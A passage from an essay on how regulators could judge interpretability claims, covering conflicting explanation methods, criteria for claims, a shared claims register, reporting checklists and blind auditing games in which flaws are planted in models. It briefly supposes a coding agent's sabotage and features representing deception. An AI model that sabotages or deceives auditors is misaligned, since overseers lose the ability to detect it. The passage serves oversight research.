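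Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The samples were small, but the participants used these tools in their work.

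Three years later, the field still had no common metric. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes the existing metrics as fragmented, subjective and easy to manipulate. It sorts them into six categories, including faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and describes several software packages that calculate them. Each package has gaps. One measures faithfulness but not robustness, for example, and another relies on synthetic data. The underlying difficulty is that nobody has a correct explanation to compare the others with.

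Seth and Sankarapu also discuss the objection that universal metrics are unrealistic because a hospital and a financial auditor need different things from an explanation. As a compromise, they suggest that everyone use a few core benchmarks, for properties such as faithfulness and robustness, and that each industry add its own. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle who would choose the core benchmarks or how to prevent manipulation.

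The history of explainable AI suggests that inventing more metrics doesn't by itself produce agreement. People who study model internals have an advantage in that they can plant flaws in a model, so they know the correct answer in at least some cases. Agreement is more likely on procedures that use planted flaws, or on minimum standards for evidence, than on a single score for understanding.

### Three criteria for a claim

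Developers and auditors might agree on the three criteria in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. A claim about a model's internals should be falsifiable (some test could prove it wrong), reproducible and predictive. Reproducibility also requires the claim to hold up when the data change somewhat.

The paper's example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose that one neuron causes the masculine form, and that in the data all doctors are male and all males are doctors. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. Both readings fit the data equally well. Only new cases, such as a female doctor, can separate them, because the two readings then predict different activations. The requirement to predict therefore also partly addresses the problem that Méloux and colleagues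 found.

None of the four families of methods that the paper rates meets all three criteria.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models have to base their answers on concepts that experts have labelled, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. Attention here means explaining an output by showing which words the model weighted most. Five of the twelve ratings are "maybe".

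These ratings are the researchers' overall judgements of whole families of methods. A regulator should apply the criteria to individual claims, since people can use the same tool well or badly. For example, "This feature represents deception" is hard to prove wrong, while "Suppressing this feature will raise the sabotage rate above 0.1% in 3,000 new trials" is a prediction that is easy to prove wrong, using a test another team could repeat.

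Developers would have to accept the criteria for the claims in their system cards, and outside auditors would have to reject claims that do not meet them. To test the criteria, two groups could apply them separately to the same claims. If the criteria work, the groups should usually reach the same verdicts, and claims that pass should survive later tests more often than those that fail.

### A shared register of claims

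Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can keep reviewing a claim after it is published. Users would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that are too small for a paper, together with the code. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered across forums, chat servers and social media, where newcomers can't easily find it.

The platform would also host proposed guidelines. Someone might propose that every study of a circuit use a certain test, citing an experiment in which the test exposed a mistake. Others could reply with evidence that the experiment was flawed. Regulators and professional auditors could consult the arguments when choosing their own rules, and check later whether the evidence had changed.

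The most useful part for release decisions is a record of what each claim depends on. If someone showed that the probe behind the coding agent's safety case was unreliable, the register would mark the claim about sabotage as doubtful and alert everyone following that claim. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace these connections and rerun code, with people checking the results. They also suggest calculating a probability for each claim, which seems premature because a precise figure could hide how uncertain its assumptions are.

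A pilot study in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) shows that researchers can catalogue claims on a common scale. The researchers classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers on a scale that runs from association, through the effects of interventions, to what would have happened in a particular case under other conditions. This let them compare the strength of a paper's wording with the strength of its method. Language models helped with the classification, which was good enough for a first draft, but 16% of the claims that the researchers verified needed correction.

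Lan and colleagues cite precedents from other fields. MIAME, published in 2001, lists the minimum that biologists should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. GRADE helps doctors rate how certain a body of medical evidence is. Both are better models for interpretability than a single score, because neither reduces a study's quality to one number that everyone must maximise.

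Some people object that it is too early for guidelines, or that guidelines would discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues answer that theirs would be minimal and open to revision. A more serious weakness is that the platform needs many active users and, as they acknowledge, has none yet. They hope people will join to build public portfolios of reviews, much as programmers build a reputation by answering questions online. An open platform would also suit academic work better than confidential evidence about frontier models, though developers could register a claim and its dependencies publicly and show the underlying data only to an auditor.

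Researchers would have to contribute to the register, developers enter their claims in it, and auditors consult it. It would be working if outsiders regularly corrected claims and developers then corrected the system cards that relied on those claims.

Fazl Barez is an author of the six-orientation survey, the three criteria and the register proposal. The proposals fit together well, but three papers with a shared author are not evidence that the whole field would accept them.

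### Common reporting

It should be easier to agree on what developers must report than on what score they must reach. Lan and colleagues list several common mistakes and a check for each. Researchers who show only favourable examples should test a random sample and report the failures. Those who might be seeing patterns in noise should run the same method on a model with random weights and confirm that the result gets worse. Those relying on a correlation should also run an intervention.

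A standard form for release decisions could require the results of these checks, along with the number of seeds, the settings the developer tried and the rival explanations it tested. The form would not favour any method, because a developer could fill it in for a probe, a circuit or a verbaliser.

Outsiders can already assess published work against a fixed list of criteria. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) rates ten interpretability papers on four dimensions and releases the evidence for each rating so that others can dispute the ratings. An auditor could rate system cards in the same way.

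Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Like mandatory internal tests, the form would also have to apply to every frontier developer, or the most candid ones would look worst. The regulator could test the form by giving two auditors the same completed copy and checking whether they identify the same weaknesses. If they reach very different conclusions, the form is missing something important.

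### Blind tests on planted flaws

Auditing games could provide a common test for companies that use different methods. An independent body would plant flaws in a model, and each developer would look for them with its own tools, without having to reveal how those tools work. Nanda's team regards such games as a good proxy task for understanding.

The organisers would have to decide which model to use. Many internal tools work only on the model they were built for. If every developer works on the same open model, the results are comparable but may have little relevance to the developers' own frontier models. Planting flaws in a copy of each developer's own model makes the test more relevant, but one company's model may be harder to audit than another's. A regulator should prefer the developer's own model for a release decision and a common model for comparing tools.

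Developers would have to provide a copy of the model, computing power and staff time, and accept that they can't see the flaws in advance. The regulator would have to trust the organisers to keep the flaws secret and to replace them after each round. There would be good reason to trust the tests if teams with high scores were also more likely to find natural flaws before customers or outside researchers did. Establishing this could take several years of releases.

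Blind tests would still leave a trade-off between missing flawed models and wrongly flagging sound ones. Suppose team A detects 90% of seriously flawed models and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, while team B detects 80% and wrongly flags 5%. If 100 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, team A misses 10 of them and wrongly flags 180 sound models, while team B misses 20 and wrongly flags 45. Choosing between the teams means deciding whether catching ten more flawed models is worth 135 more false alarms. Interpretability researchers have no special authority over that choice, but a regulator can make it and defend it in public.
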